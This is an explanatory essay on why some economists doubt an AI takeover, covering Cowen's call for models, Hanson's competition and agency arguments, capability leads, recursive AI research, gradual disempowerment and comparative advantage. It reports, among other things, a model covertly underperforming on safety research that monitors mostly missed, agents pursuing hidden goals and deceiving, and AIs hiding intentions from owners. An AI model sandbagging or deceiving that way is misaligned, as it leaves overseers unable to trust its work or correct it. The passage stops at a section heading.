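# Why some economists doubt AI takeover: competition, costly conflict, trade and property rights

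## What Cowen asked for in 2023 and what economists mean by equilibrium

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world's resources or institutions against human wishes, by force or otherwise. People who fear one usually have in mind an AI that is both misaligned (it pursues goals its makers and users do not want) and superintelligent (it is far more capable than humans at nearly every task). They argue that such an AI could take what it wanted from humans and would have no reason to hold back.

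Some economists doubt that AIs will take over. Economics studies how parties that want different things coexist, such as rival firms or neighbouring states, and these economists expect AIs to face the same limits: competitors who push back, fights that would lose them more than they gain, customers worth keeping, and property law that even the strong need. The main dispute is whether those limits would hold against a superintelligence. A second dispute, which Tyler Cowen did most to start, arose in 2023 over what form arguments about AI takeover should take.

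### Cowen's challenge

Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University and co-founded the blog Marginal Revolution. In May 2023 he discussed AI with the economist Russ Roberts on Roberts's podcast, EconTalk. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he shared the show's summary: the "worriers" need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

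The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes the two passages that people went on to argue about. Cowen was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI catastrophe, and others who complained that they had published their concerns for twenty years and nobody listened. He said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world. He pointed out that COVID and climate change have many models, which people can examine even if they dislike them, and which researchers then test against data. For AI, he said, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." He added that he was not dismissing any idea, only inviting those worried about AI to join the discourse of science: "Show us your models. Let us see their assumptions".

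A month earlier, in Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), Cowen had asked for something stricter. He asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or calibration, that worked towards the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. Its answer listed a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but stated that the report had no formal model and the book was not a refereed article. Cowen took this to mean that no such paper existed. He reasoned that if the chance of catastrophe were 99 per cent, or 80, or even 30, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics, and people who think the whole future is at stake should be obsessed with doing so.

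Cowen combined two different demands, one for a refereed paper and one for a model of the process. A refereed paper is a credential, and its absence is mainly evidence that the community tends to publish on blogs instead. A model is an argument that outsiders can examine and criticize. Cowen acknowledged that "none of this means the claims about extreme risk are wrong".

According to *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a 2024 post that did attempt a model, the people Cowen addressed basically ignored him. Its author had also ignored him at first, thinking that the case was too simple to need a model, that assumptions could too easily be chosen to produce any result, and that Cowen was unlikely to change his mind. Under the forum post, one commenter pointed to a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the danger into a chain of steps and multiplies their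 probabilities, but doubted that Cowen would like it. That doubt was reasonable, because the probabilities in such a chain are the author's own estimates and the chain doesn't model agents making choices. Another commenter had built a small simulation in which alignment rises at first, then collapses once AIs become better at deceiving humans than humans are at overseeing them. The commenter said Cowen agreed that it was cool but not real evidence. A third rejected the whole exercise as "pretense of knowledge", a phrase that the economist Friedrich Hayek made famous as a warning to his own profession.

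Cowen's comparison with COVID is imperfect, because epidemiologists can check a forecast against next week's case counts, while there is no record of past AI takeovers to check a model against. But a model can be useful before any data arrive, because its builder must write down the assumptions, and a sceptic can then say which one is false.

By August 2026 Cowen was challenging people worried about AI in a different way. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he told them to buy put options well "out of the money". A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a price fixed in advance. When that price is far below the current one, the put costs little and pays only in a crash. Cowen wrote that five or ten thousand a year would be enough, and he suspected that worriers who declined did not, deep down, expect things to go so badly. The journalist Tom Chivers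 had already objected that the most likely outcome is a boom, and that in the unlikely one everybody is dead and no bet pays. Cowen answered that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios pass through stages of visible catastrophe, when the owner of a put could cash in.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, sided mostly with Chivers. He had heard people worried about AI safety give bullish investment advice, such as "buy Nvidia", because for an investor the expected acceleration of AI outweighs the chance of extinction. He found it a little embarrassing that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism. The bet does distinguish people who expect a slow, visible disaster from those who expect a sudden one after a boom. It doesn't test whether an AI would gain from a takeover, and Cowen's 2023 request was better suited to that question.

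### Models and the two kinds of equilibrium

An economic model starts with agents, which can be households, firms, states or, in this debate, AIs. Each agent has a goal, usually written as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that are better for that agent. Each also faces constraints, such as a budget, a stock of goods or a list of permitted actions. The economist then works out what happens when all the agents pursue their goals at once, and looks for an equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. This definition doesn't require the outcome to be good for everyone, so a world in which AIs own everything and humans starve can be an equilibrium.

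In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Robin Hanson, also an economist at George Mason, responds to the worry that this theory may not apply to minds unlike any that economists have studied. He argues that most economic theory already describes the abstract agents of game theory, "who always make exactly the best possible move". On that view, a superintelligence is closer to the textbook agent than any human is. This is not entirely reassuring, because a textbook agent also robs its neighbours whenever robbery is the best move.

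Whether robbery is a possible move depends on which kind of equilibrium the economist means. Suppose two people share an island. The baker owns 12 loaves, the fisher owns 6 fish, and each wants to spend half their wealth on bread and half on fish. At a price of two loaves per fish, the baker keeps 6 loaves and trades the other 6 for 3 fish, which is exactly how many the fisher wants to sell. At one loaf per fish, the baker would want 6 fish and the fisher would want to keep 3. Together they would want 9 fish when only 6 exist, so the price would rise.

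Two loaves per fish is a market equilibrium, or Walrasian equilibrium after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. Every trader gets the best bundle they can afford at the going prices, and supply meets demand for every good. Theft has no place in this account. Each trader's property is secure before the analysis begins, and goods change hands only by sale. (The 2024 post keeps the market and lifts that restriction for one trader, a superintelligent AI.)

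Now let the baker attack. Victory brings all the food on the island, worth 24 loaves at the old price, and defeat leaves the baker with nothing. Let *q* be the baker's chance of winning and *c* the cost of the fight, counted in loaves. Trade leaves the baker with food worth 12 loaves, so on average an attack pays when

24*q* − *c* > 12.

If the two are evenly matched, *q* is one half, and any loss from fighting makes it worse than trading for both the baker and the fisher, so peace lasts without anyone enforcing it. If fighting uses up 3 loaves, the baker needs a better than 62.5 per cent chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile. At 90 per cent, an attack leaves the baker with 18.6 loaves on average, against 12 from trade, so peace no longer holds.

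This second analysis concerns strategic equilibrium, also called Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash. In it, each party's choice is its best reply to what the others do, out of all its options, which can include force. The food, the tastes and the market price are the same whether the baker's chance is 50 or 90 per cent, so an economist who looks only at the market couldn't tell a peaceful island from one where a robbery is about to happen. A forecast that AIs will trade with humans because they gain from trade is therefore incomplete until someone has also shown that they would gain less from seizure.

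### Four reasons to expect peace

Cowen has mostly asked for models and left others to make the detailed case for calm. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as having "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world", but the quotation doesn't give a mechanism. When Hanson published his essay, Cowen reprinted parts of it in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) and called it "common sense throughout". In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that humanity faces many dangers besides AI and that more intelligence is more likely to help against them than to hurt, a reason that has little to do with equilibrium. The four intuitions below are easiest to find in Hanson and later writers, and each concerns a different part of the baker's calculation.

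Many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Hanson expects many organisations to supply AIs, each with "many similarly able competitors", so an AI that tried to rob someone would face the others as well as its victim. On the island, neighbours who help the fisher lower *q*. This protects humans only if no AI or alliance of AIs can overpower the rest, and if the other AIs have some reason to defend what humans own rather than join the robbery and share the loot.

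Conflict is costly because it destroys things that both sides could have used, so two parties who see this should prefer almost any settlement to a war. Hanson argues that in the last few centuries people have usually done better by drawing enemies into trade and exchange than by trying to control, destroy or isolate them. In the example, costly conflict means a large *c*. This assumes that humans can inflict losses on the AI that are large relative to what it stands to win, since a war that ruined only the humans would not deter it.

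The third intuition rests on gains from trade, meaning how much better off the parties are with a voluntary exchange than without one. If a seller would accept 60 dollars for a boat and a buyer would pay up to 100, a sale at any price in between benefits both, and their combined gain is 40 dollars. Both parties can gain even when one is better at making everything, and *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* reports that some people have seen this as a reason to trust powerful AIs. Cowen predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI agents will "replicate markets on their own", and that a person who needs a proofreader will hire one from the AI sector and pay in Bitcoin. He did not say that this trade would prevent a takeover.

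In the island example, if the baker and the fisher trade existing food only once, the baker can never get more by trading than by taking everything, leaving aside the losses and risk of a fight. Trade therefore protects the fisher only if the fisher, left alive with the boat and beach, will keep supplying more than the baker could get by using them alone. Likewise, trade protects humans only if humans who keep their land and energy are worth more to the AI as suppliers than the land and energy would be if the AI used them itself.

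The last argument concerns property rights. Those who expropriate others, taking their property without consent or payment, may later have their own taken. Hanson argues that fear of punishment restrains people more than kindness does, and that anyone who starts a violent grab for others' assets should worry about "sequel revolutions" in which they become the targets. Years earlier, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he had compared humans among vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need neighbours who respect their savings. Hanson thought robots would respect humans' savings if the same law kept the peace among robots and between robots and humans. In the baker's calculation, the risk of being expropriated later is another reason not to attack. It matters only if the AIs care enough about the future and cannot rob humans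 while leaving their own property rules intact.

Critics have two main replies. The first is that one AI could gain a decisive capability lead, large enough to overpower all others at little cost to itself, which would push *q* towards one and *c* towards zero. In that case, a superintelligence indifferent to humans would not give up even the small share of sunlight that reaches Earth, as Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The second reply is that, even without a single leader, AIs with different goals could coordinate among themselves and leave humans out. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* concerns this possibility, which the 2024 post describes as AIs that "find a way to coordinate and split the spoils".

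## Robin Hanson's forecast of many competing AIs, and the lead that would upset it

Hanson's case against a takeover is a forecast based on how other technologies have developed. In the Quillette essay, he argues that innovation has nearly always come in small pieces, in both biology and human history. The industrial revolution and the computer age brought fast change, but even then a single breakthrough rarely transformed everything at once. If AI develops the same way, no developer can get far ahead of the others with a single discovery.

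Many organisations will therefore supply AIs of similar ability, and Hanson expects law and competition to discipline these suppliers. They are liable for damage their AIs cause, and customers can leave a supplier whose AI misbehaves. Testing costs little compared with paying damages or losing customers, so suppliers have good reason to test extensively, including in unusual situations and for deception. In this way makers and customers roughly choose the goals AIs act on, and they mostly bear the loss when something goes wrong.

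Some AIs will slip out of control anyway. Hanson compares the worst cases to a military coup, or to managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are disasters for the organisation but usually not for the rest of the world. In an early 2023 blog post, he argued that humans as a whole would do fine as long as each venture was only a small part of the economy. Where a failure could hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps make insurance compulsory.

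Hanson's forecast depends mostly on the size of the ventures. Other countries can respond to a coup in one small country, but a coup in a firm that ran half the world's data centres might leave nobody able to respond. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how AI could produce such firms. One AI system can do many kinds of work and serve customers anywhere, and building it takes a lot of capital and secret know-how. Competing governments may also free their AI companies from ordinary regulation, which would help those companies absorb energy, logistics and many other industries, in what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole". He presents this as a tail risk, and he worries more about the humans who would own the companies than about the AIs. He says the risk depends on how cheaply competitors can catch up with the best models.

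### Agency rents

In economics, an agent is anyone whom someone else, the principal, pays to act on their behalf. The principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent can keep something extra, which economists call an agency rent. Suppose a building's owner hires a manager for $50,000 a year, the least the manager would accept. If the manager can also pad the repair bills by $5,000 without anyone noticing, that $5,000 is an agency rent. The owner can lose more than the manager gains, for instance if the manager skips inspections and the roof collapses.

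Hanson treats control over AIs as another case of this problem. Company bosses, charity directors and political leaders all collect rents today, and competition between organisations keeps those rents bearable. AIs might collect more, because humans would be slower and less competent than the AIs they employed, and culturally distant from them. He thinks even two to four times today's rents would be tolerable and would leave humans with "a rich and growing future".

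Whether Hanson is right depends on how large agents' rents are now. If agents keep 5 per cent of the value they manage, a fourfold rise takes their share to 20 per cent and cuts the principals' share from 95 per cent to 80. Economic growth of 19 per cent would make up that loss. But if agents already keep 20 per cent, a fourfold rise cuts the principals' share from 80 per cent to 20, and the economy would have to quadruple to make up the loss. Hanson calls present rents "non-trivial" but gives no figure.

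He also doubts that rents rise with the agent's intelligence. He wrote *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) in response to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had described AIs getting steadily better at hitting measurable targets, such as profit, and at gaining influence, until humans have lost control without any single moment of defeat. Hanson objected that economists have studied agency problems closely and haven't found smarter agents to be more troublesome, all else equal. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational agent, and the rents are still modest. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch looking for people to manage the kingdom, and wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable agents.

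Boy kings have not always been safe from their regents. Edward V was twelve when he became king of England in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne. In his reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong objected that models of agency assume that someone can enforce the contract. A boy king's arrangement with his regent depends on lords who will fight to uphold it. Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which a human employing a superintelligence would not.

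Hanson himself says that agency problems are harder when the principal can't observe agents' actions and when agents coordinate easily. Greater intelligence could worsen both, so the phrase "all else equal" excludes much of what people fear. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* is right that AI control belongs in the principal-agent literature, but the tools of that literature can also support a more pessimistic conclusion. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies them to language-model agents because of evidence that such agents pursue hidden goals and deceive humans and one another.

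Christiano has said that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AIs would accumulate, eventually gaining more influence than humans. Hanson accepts that AIs that earn more than humans could save until they own most capital, but he doesn't regard that as an apocalypse.

### What a sudden takeover would need

Competition would be no help if one AI outgrew everybody else. Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about this possibility, which they call "foom", since the years when they shared a blog. In a foom, one AI venture goes from tiny beside the world economy to more powerful than all the rest of it, other AIs included. Hanson puts the chance at much less than one per cent, because he thinks it requires many unlikely things at once:

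- A single small venture finds one extremely powerful innovation.
- It keeps rivals from using that innovation while its AI grows.
- The AI becomes far more capable than the others in almost every area that matters.
- It manages its own enormous operations without the coordination problems that plague large organisations.
- It is an agent with plans and goals of its own rather than a tool.
- Its goals end up radically different from those its owners tested for.
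- The owners fail to notice in time, either because the growth is too fast or because the AI hides its intentions.

A long list of conditions makes an event improbable only if every condition is necessary and they don't tend to occur together. An AI that was very good at improving AI would probably grow quickly, improve at many tasks and get better at managing itself, all because of that skill. Some of the conditions are also unnecessary. The growth could begin inside a large developer that already had a good share of the world's computers, and the AI's goals need not change along the way if they were wrong from the start and testing missed it.

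One of Hanson's reasons for calm has weakened. In 2023 he remarked that the new chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which were self-improving agents with hidden intentions. That was fair then, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in early 2026, a "50% horizon" of about 12 hours. This means that it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long, and tasks that long require planning.

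Hanson thought it quite unlikely that owners who test and watch a profitable AI would miss a radical change in its goals. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, is a partial test of that claim. One model did worse work when the task was safety research, and didn't tell anyone. An earlier model showed essentially no such gap, and in the new one the gap grew during training. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, but staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked, and the company measured the effect by comparing the model's performance on matched tasks.

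OpenAI did notice the change, as Hanson predicted an owner would, and published what it found. But routine monitoring missed the change, which was caught by people and a special experiment, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause. The change was also narrow. It went along with ethical doubts about some of the work, which is far from wanting to seize power. The episode raises doubts about how quickly owners detect problems. A delay of a few months does little harm if AI improves slowly, but the owner could lose everything if AI improves very fast.

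### What a lead is worth

The same is true of a rival who is a few months behind. Suppose two AIs improve along the same path, one following the other at a fixed distance in time. The leader's advantage is then whatever it has gained during that time. If capability doubles at a steady rate,

capability ratio = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

With a lead of three months and a doubling time of twelve months, the ratio is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. With the same lead and a doubling time of one month, it is 2^3, or 8.

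| Doubling time | Ratio with a 3-month lead | Ratio with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

In this illustrative table, "capability" stands for any measure that doubles, such as the length of the tasks an AI can finish. Nobody knows how such a measure translates into the power to overcome others.

A crude calculation with the baker and the fisher shows why the doubling time matters. It assumes that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. The baker needed a better than 62.5 per cent chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile. A baker 1.19 times as strong as the fisher wins 54 per cent of the time and prefers to trade, while one 8 times as strong wins 89 per cent of the time and attacks. If the lead stays at three months, the baker switches from trading to attacking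 when the doubling time drops to about four months. Hanson would point out that defenders can join forces. If ten equal fishers fought together, a baker 8 times as strong as each of them would win only 44 per cent of the time.

Hanson expects that in the next few centuries the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will go through a transition of roughly a decade and then double every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, and he considers a decade plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with alignment. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* traces the decade estimate to his extrapolation from a table of earlier growth periods, of which there have been very few. Even if the estimate is right, a three-month lead would make the leader twice as capable once the economy doubles every three months.

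Hanson could answer that leads would shrink too. If AIs do the copying, a rival might need three days for what now takes three months. The ratio between leader and rival depends on how many doublings the lead lasts, so it stays the same if catching up speeds up as much as everything else. Working out how a published model does something would get faster, but building a chip factory or getting permission for a power plant might not. A leader could also stop publishing.

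### The gaps between developers in late 2026

Evidence on today's leads mostly favours Hanson. Google, for example, had fallen well behind but caught up with one release. The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. On 30 September, Google's first large proprietary model in over seven months scored 53 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that was 23 points above Google's previous large model.

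First place then changed hands quickly. On 27 October Anthropic led with 58, ahead of OpenAI at 57 and Google at 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later Google led with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November Google had a still better model, at 61, but it ranked only third, behind newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). One-point differences don't mean much, because the scores depend on which tests are used. The Google model that trailed GPT-6 Astra by seven points in October had tied with it in September, before the set of tests changed.

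Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long an ability takes to spread beyond the leading developers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months over the first months of 2026.

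The lag varies with the skill and the test. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten on those with private ones, probably because developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident.

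According to Mozilla's figures, open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). The task length for open models has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

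These leads are short, which counts against both Carvalho's scenario and a foom. A model that trails the leader can also still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A leader who started a fight would face rivals able to do damage, so in the baker's terms, *c* would not fall to zero.

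But all these comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company whose AI had begun to improve itself rapidly would have strong reason to keep it private for a while, so its lead would show up last in an index of public models.

### Whether AI research could feed on itself

A doubling time of a month would probably require AIs that do AI research, so that better AIs produce better AIs. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have modelled this loop with the economics of growth, and *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026, summarises their approach. Everything turns on a number *r*, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. (Software that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the computing.)

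The threshold is *r* = 1. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the speed of research. Each doubling of total research effort then makes research 2^*r* times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes 2 ÷ 2^*r* times as long. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and progress speeds up until some other limit stops it. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long, and progress slows down.

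An explosion would also increase the advantage that a lead of a few months gives. If *r* = 2, the first round lasts twelve months, and a rival follows the same path three months behind, the leader's software is 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's after twelve months. The ratio rises to 2.25 after eighteen months, 4 after twenty-one, and 9 six weeks later. This too is only an illustration, and it assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader.

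Estimates of *r* are unreliable. *The case for AI property rights* reports figures below 1 for areas with good measurements, such as soybean yields, but between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. Many software estimates use rough stand-ins for research effort, such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. The best data, from a chess program whose developers recorded every change, give the lowest estimate. For recent AI, the essay puts the chance that *r* exceeds 1 at maybe 50 per cent.

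Its author still gives a software explosion only a 5 to 10 per cent chance. Past gains came while chips and data were also growing, and in an explosion there would be no time to make many more chips. The AIs would also have to produce their own data, which works for chess but not for geography. Lowering the estimate for these reasons is sensible, though the size of the reduction is a judgement rather than a measurement. The estimate is still well above Hanson's figure of much less than one per cent for a foom. The two are compatible because several developers could go through an explosion together without any of them becoming dominant.

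The loop can't start until AIs can do the research. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. This is evidence that people were still doing an important part of the work that autumn, but it isn't evidence about *r*, which describes what happens once people no longer do that part.

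### Competition that leaves humans out

Keeping the gap between rival AIs small does not narrow the gap between AIs and humans. If ten AIs each have a strength of 100 and humanity has a strength of 1, no AI can dominate the other nine, but humans could vanish without disturbing that balance of power. Competition may even widen the gap between AIs and humans, because each release that brings Google level with OpenAI takes both of them further beyond what people can do.

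Humans could lose out in such a world without any AI attacking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they depend on humans. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, which they have mainly because firms need their work. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to educate people and let them vote.

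AI would weaken these ties one decision at a time. A firm that lets AIs choose its investments and suppliers makes better and faster decisions than one where humans check everything, and it takes the cautious firm's customers. Money then flows to the AIs' owners instead of to workers. Companies that profit from this use their wealth to influence law and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. The competition that Hanson relies on for discipline drives this process, without any need for a coordinated grab for power.

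Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich or get richer but lose their influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

A falling share of total wealth can leave humans able to buy less of some things, even as they grow richer. Suppose humans own 90 per cent of all wealth and AIs own 10 per cent, and that human wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and AI wealth by 20 per cent. After fifty years humans are 117 times richer, and their share has dropped to about 10 per cent. They can buy far more of anything that becomes cheap to produce. But if the price of land rises in step with total wealth, their savings will buy only about a ninth as much land as at the start.

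Hanson anticipated much of this. His Quillette essay divides the world into three groups: AIs; those who own AIs and the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land; and everyone else. He expects the first two groups to gain relative to the third, which includes almost everyone. If the change came suddenly, he writes, most humans might starve unless there was enough charity. His remedy is for people, or benefactors on their behalf, to buy "robots-took-most-jobs insurance". It would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of the assets AIs need, and only if AI suddenly took most jobs. He would probably also answer Kulveit and colleagues by saying that humans should own things. The family in the example above already owns land, so it wouldn't need to buy any.

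Hanson minds the loss of influence much less than they do. He grants that humans might no longer be at the centre of running civilisation, and has written elsewhere that every generation loses control of the world to the next. He thought preventing this would be very hard and not obviously worth the trouble. People can accept that if they think of AIs as descendants, but not if they think of them as machines with strange goals, and economics can't settle which view is right.

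David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, doubts that ownership is enough. In an interview with Wiblin, he pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Hanson could reply that the aristocrats didn't starve, and that they held the wrong assets, since a worldwide portfolio would have included the cotton mills. A worse problem is that the insurance pays out after most of its holders have stopped being useful as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Somebody would still have to make the insurer pay, and Hanson relies on AIs needing the same law among themselves to make that happen.

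Kulveit and colleagues make a large assumption of their own, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose their place. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, finds the same assumption in all of them. A society in which most people were losing their incomes might not let this continue, at least while those people could still vote or strike. The scenario also requires human work to lose nearly all its value. Hanson, who wants people to live on what they own, doesn't contest that point, but it conflicts with a much older argument in economics that even a worker who is worse at everything still has something to sell.

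## Comparative advantage: what trade theory promises humans and what it does not

The argument goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who in 1817 described England and Portugal trading cloth for wine. Portugal could make both with less labour than England, yet both countries gained from the trade. The gains depend on each producer's opportunity cost, which is how much of one good it gives up to make a unit of the other. Whoever gives up less to make a good has a comparative advantage in it. A producer that is better at making both goods also gives up more of one for each hour it spends on the other. With two goods, each producer therefore has a comparative advantage in one of them, unless their opportunity costs are equal.

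### Trading lessons for reports

In an illustrative example, an AI can produce 1,000 reports or 100 lessons in an hour, and a human can produce one report or one lesson.

| | Reports per hour | Lessons per hour | Cost of one lesson | Cost of one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 reports | 0.1 lessons |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 report | 1 lesson |

The human gives up one report to make a lesson and the AI gives up ten, so the human should teach and the AI should write. Both gain at any exchange rate between one and ten reports per lesson. At five reports per lesson, the human gets five reports for an hour of teaching instead of five hours of writing. The AI writes those reports in 18 seconds, while making the lesson itself would take 36.

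Getting better at everything doesn't remove a comparative advantage. If the AI became ten times faster at both jobs, a lesson would still cost it ten reports. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, makes this point with two people who grow carrots and bananas, and adds a general rule. A firm uses a human for a task when the wage, divided by the human's hourly output, is lower than the price of an AI-hour divided by the AI's hourly output. The rule puts a ceiling on the wage:

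wage ≤ price of an AI-hour × (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour).

If an AI-hour costs one dollar and a lesson from the AI costs one cent, nobody will pay a human more than a cent for the same lesson. A human who takes an hour to teach it therefore can't earn more than a cent an hour. The human still gains from trade, because a cent buys ten reports that would take the human ten hours to write. But if a day's food costs two dollars, the human has to teach for at least 200 hours to pay for it.

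Ricardo's theorem is about who should do which job, but it sets no minimum for what the job pays. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same objection and adds that the theorem does not determine how many jobs there are or who gets the gains. Hendrickson expects wages to fall relative to the price of computing until humans are the cheaper choice for some tasks. He concedes that this is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everyone ends up at subsistence.

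The price of a lesson falls between one and ten reports, depending on the size of the AI economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that when one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. If there are many more AI-hours than human hours, humans cannot meet the demand for lessons, so AIs make lessons too. The price of a lesson is then ten reports, the number an AI gives up to make one.

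At an exchange rate of ten reports for a lesson, the human gets the whole gain from the trade. The AI spends 36 seconds writing the reports, exactly as long as it would take to make the lesson itself, so it would lose nothing if the human disappeared. This weakens the theory that trade would deter an AI from attacking.

### Noah Smith on scarce computing power

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, made the best-known case that human wages could stay high. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he grants that AI may one day be better than people at every task. He compares it to a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because an hour spent on deals is worth more than an hour spent typing. Computing power, or compute, will always be limited, just as the investor's hours are.

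In Smith's main example, a unit of compute working as a doctor produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. With the AI as engineer and the human as doctor, the total is $2,200. With the AI as doctor, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn at something else, which is less than $200. So the human keeps the doctor's job despite producing a fifth as much value in it as the AI would.

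The human keeps the job only while compute is scarce. Suppose a second unit becomes available, and its best use outside medicine is worth $500. Using that unit as the doctor adds $800 to the value of the appointment and gives up only $500, so the human loses it.

Readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap. Smith answered that more AI makes society richer, and that the extra spending raises the value of AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost of AI rises without limit. He is right that something can be cheap to make and still be too valuable to waste. But the wage ceiling also depends on how much faster the AI is than a human at the task. If the price of an AI-hour rose from one dollar to 100 while the AI became 100 times faster than before at making lessons, a human teacher would still earn at most a cent an hour. The wage can rise only if the price of an AI-hour grows faster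 than the AI's speed advantage.

Smith made an exception for energy. Compute limits only AIs, but people need energy too, and the owners of AI could bid up energy's price until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He mentioned farms that use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short, and cash crops that are thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s. He expected governments to step in if this happened. He also thought the cost of chip factories, which doubles about every four years, might limit AI before energy did.

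Smith republished the essay in 2026 with a preface correcting readers who thought he had promised everyone a good job. He wrote that he had only called this possible, and that one way it could happen was through limits on AI that don't apply to humans. He now presents the essay as an argument for laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy, though perhaps not for a hard cap. On this argument, high wages depend on governments still being able to overrule the AIs and their owners.

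His views on catastrophe have changed more. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) compares the human future to sleeping next to a tiger. Soon afterwards, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith (2026) wrote that he was much more worried about AI killing people than he had been in 2023. His greatest fear is a terrorist who uses AI to design viruses. He also describes an AI that could do without humans because it controls its whole supply chain, from mines to chip and robot factories. He thinks this is some way off and expects an AI that advanced to prefer coexistence, because smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. That argument rests on character rather than comparative advantage.

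### Wages after full automation

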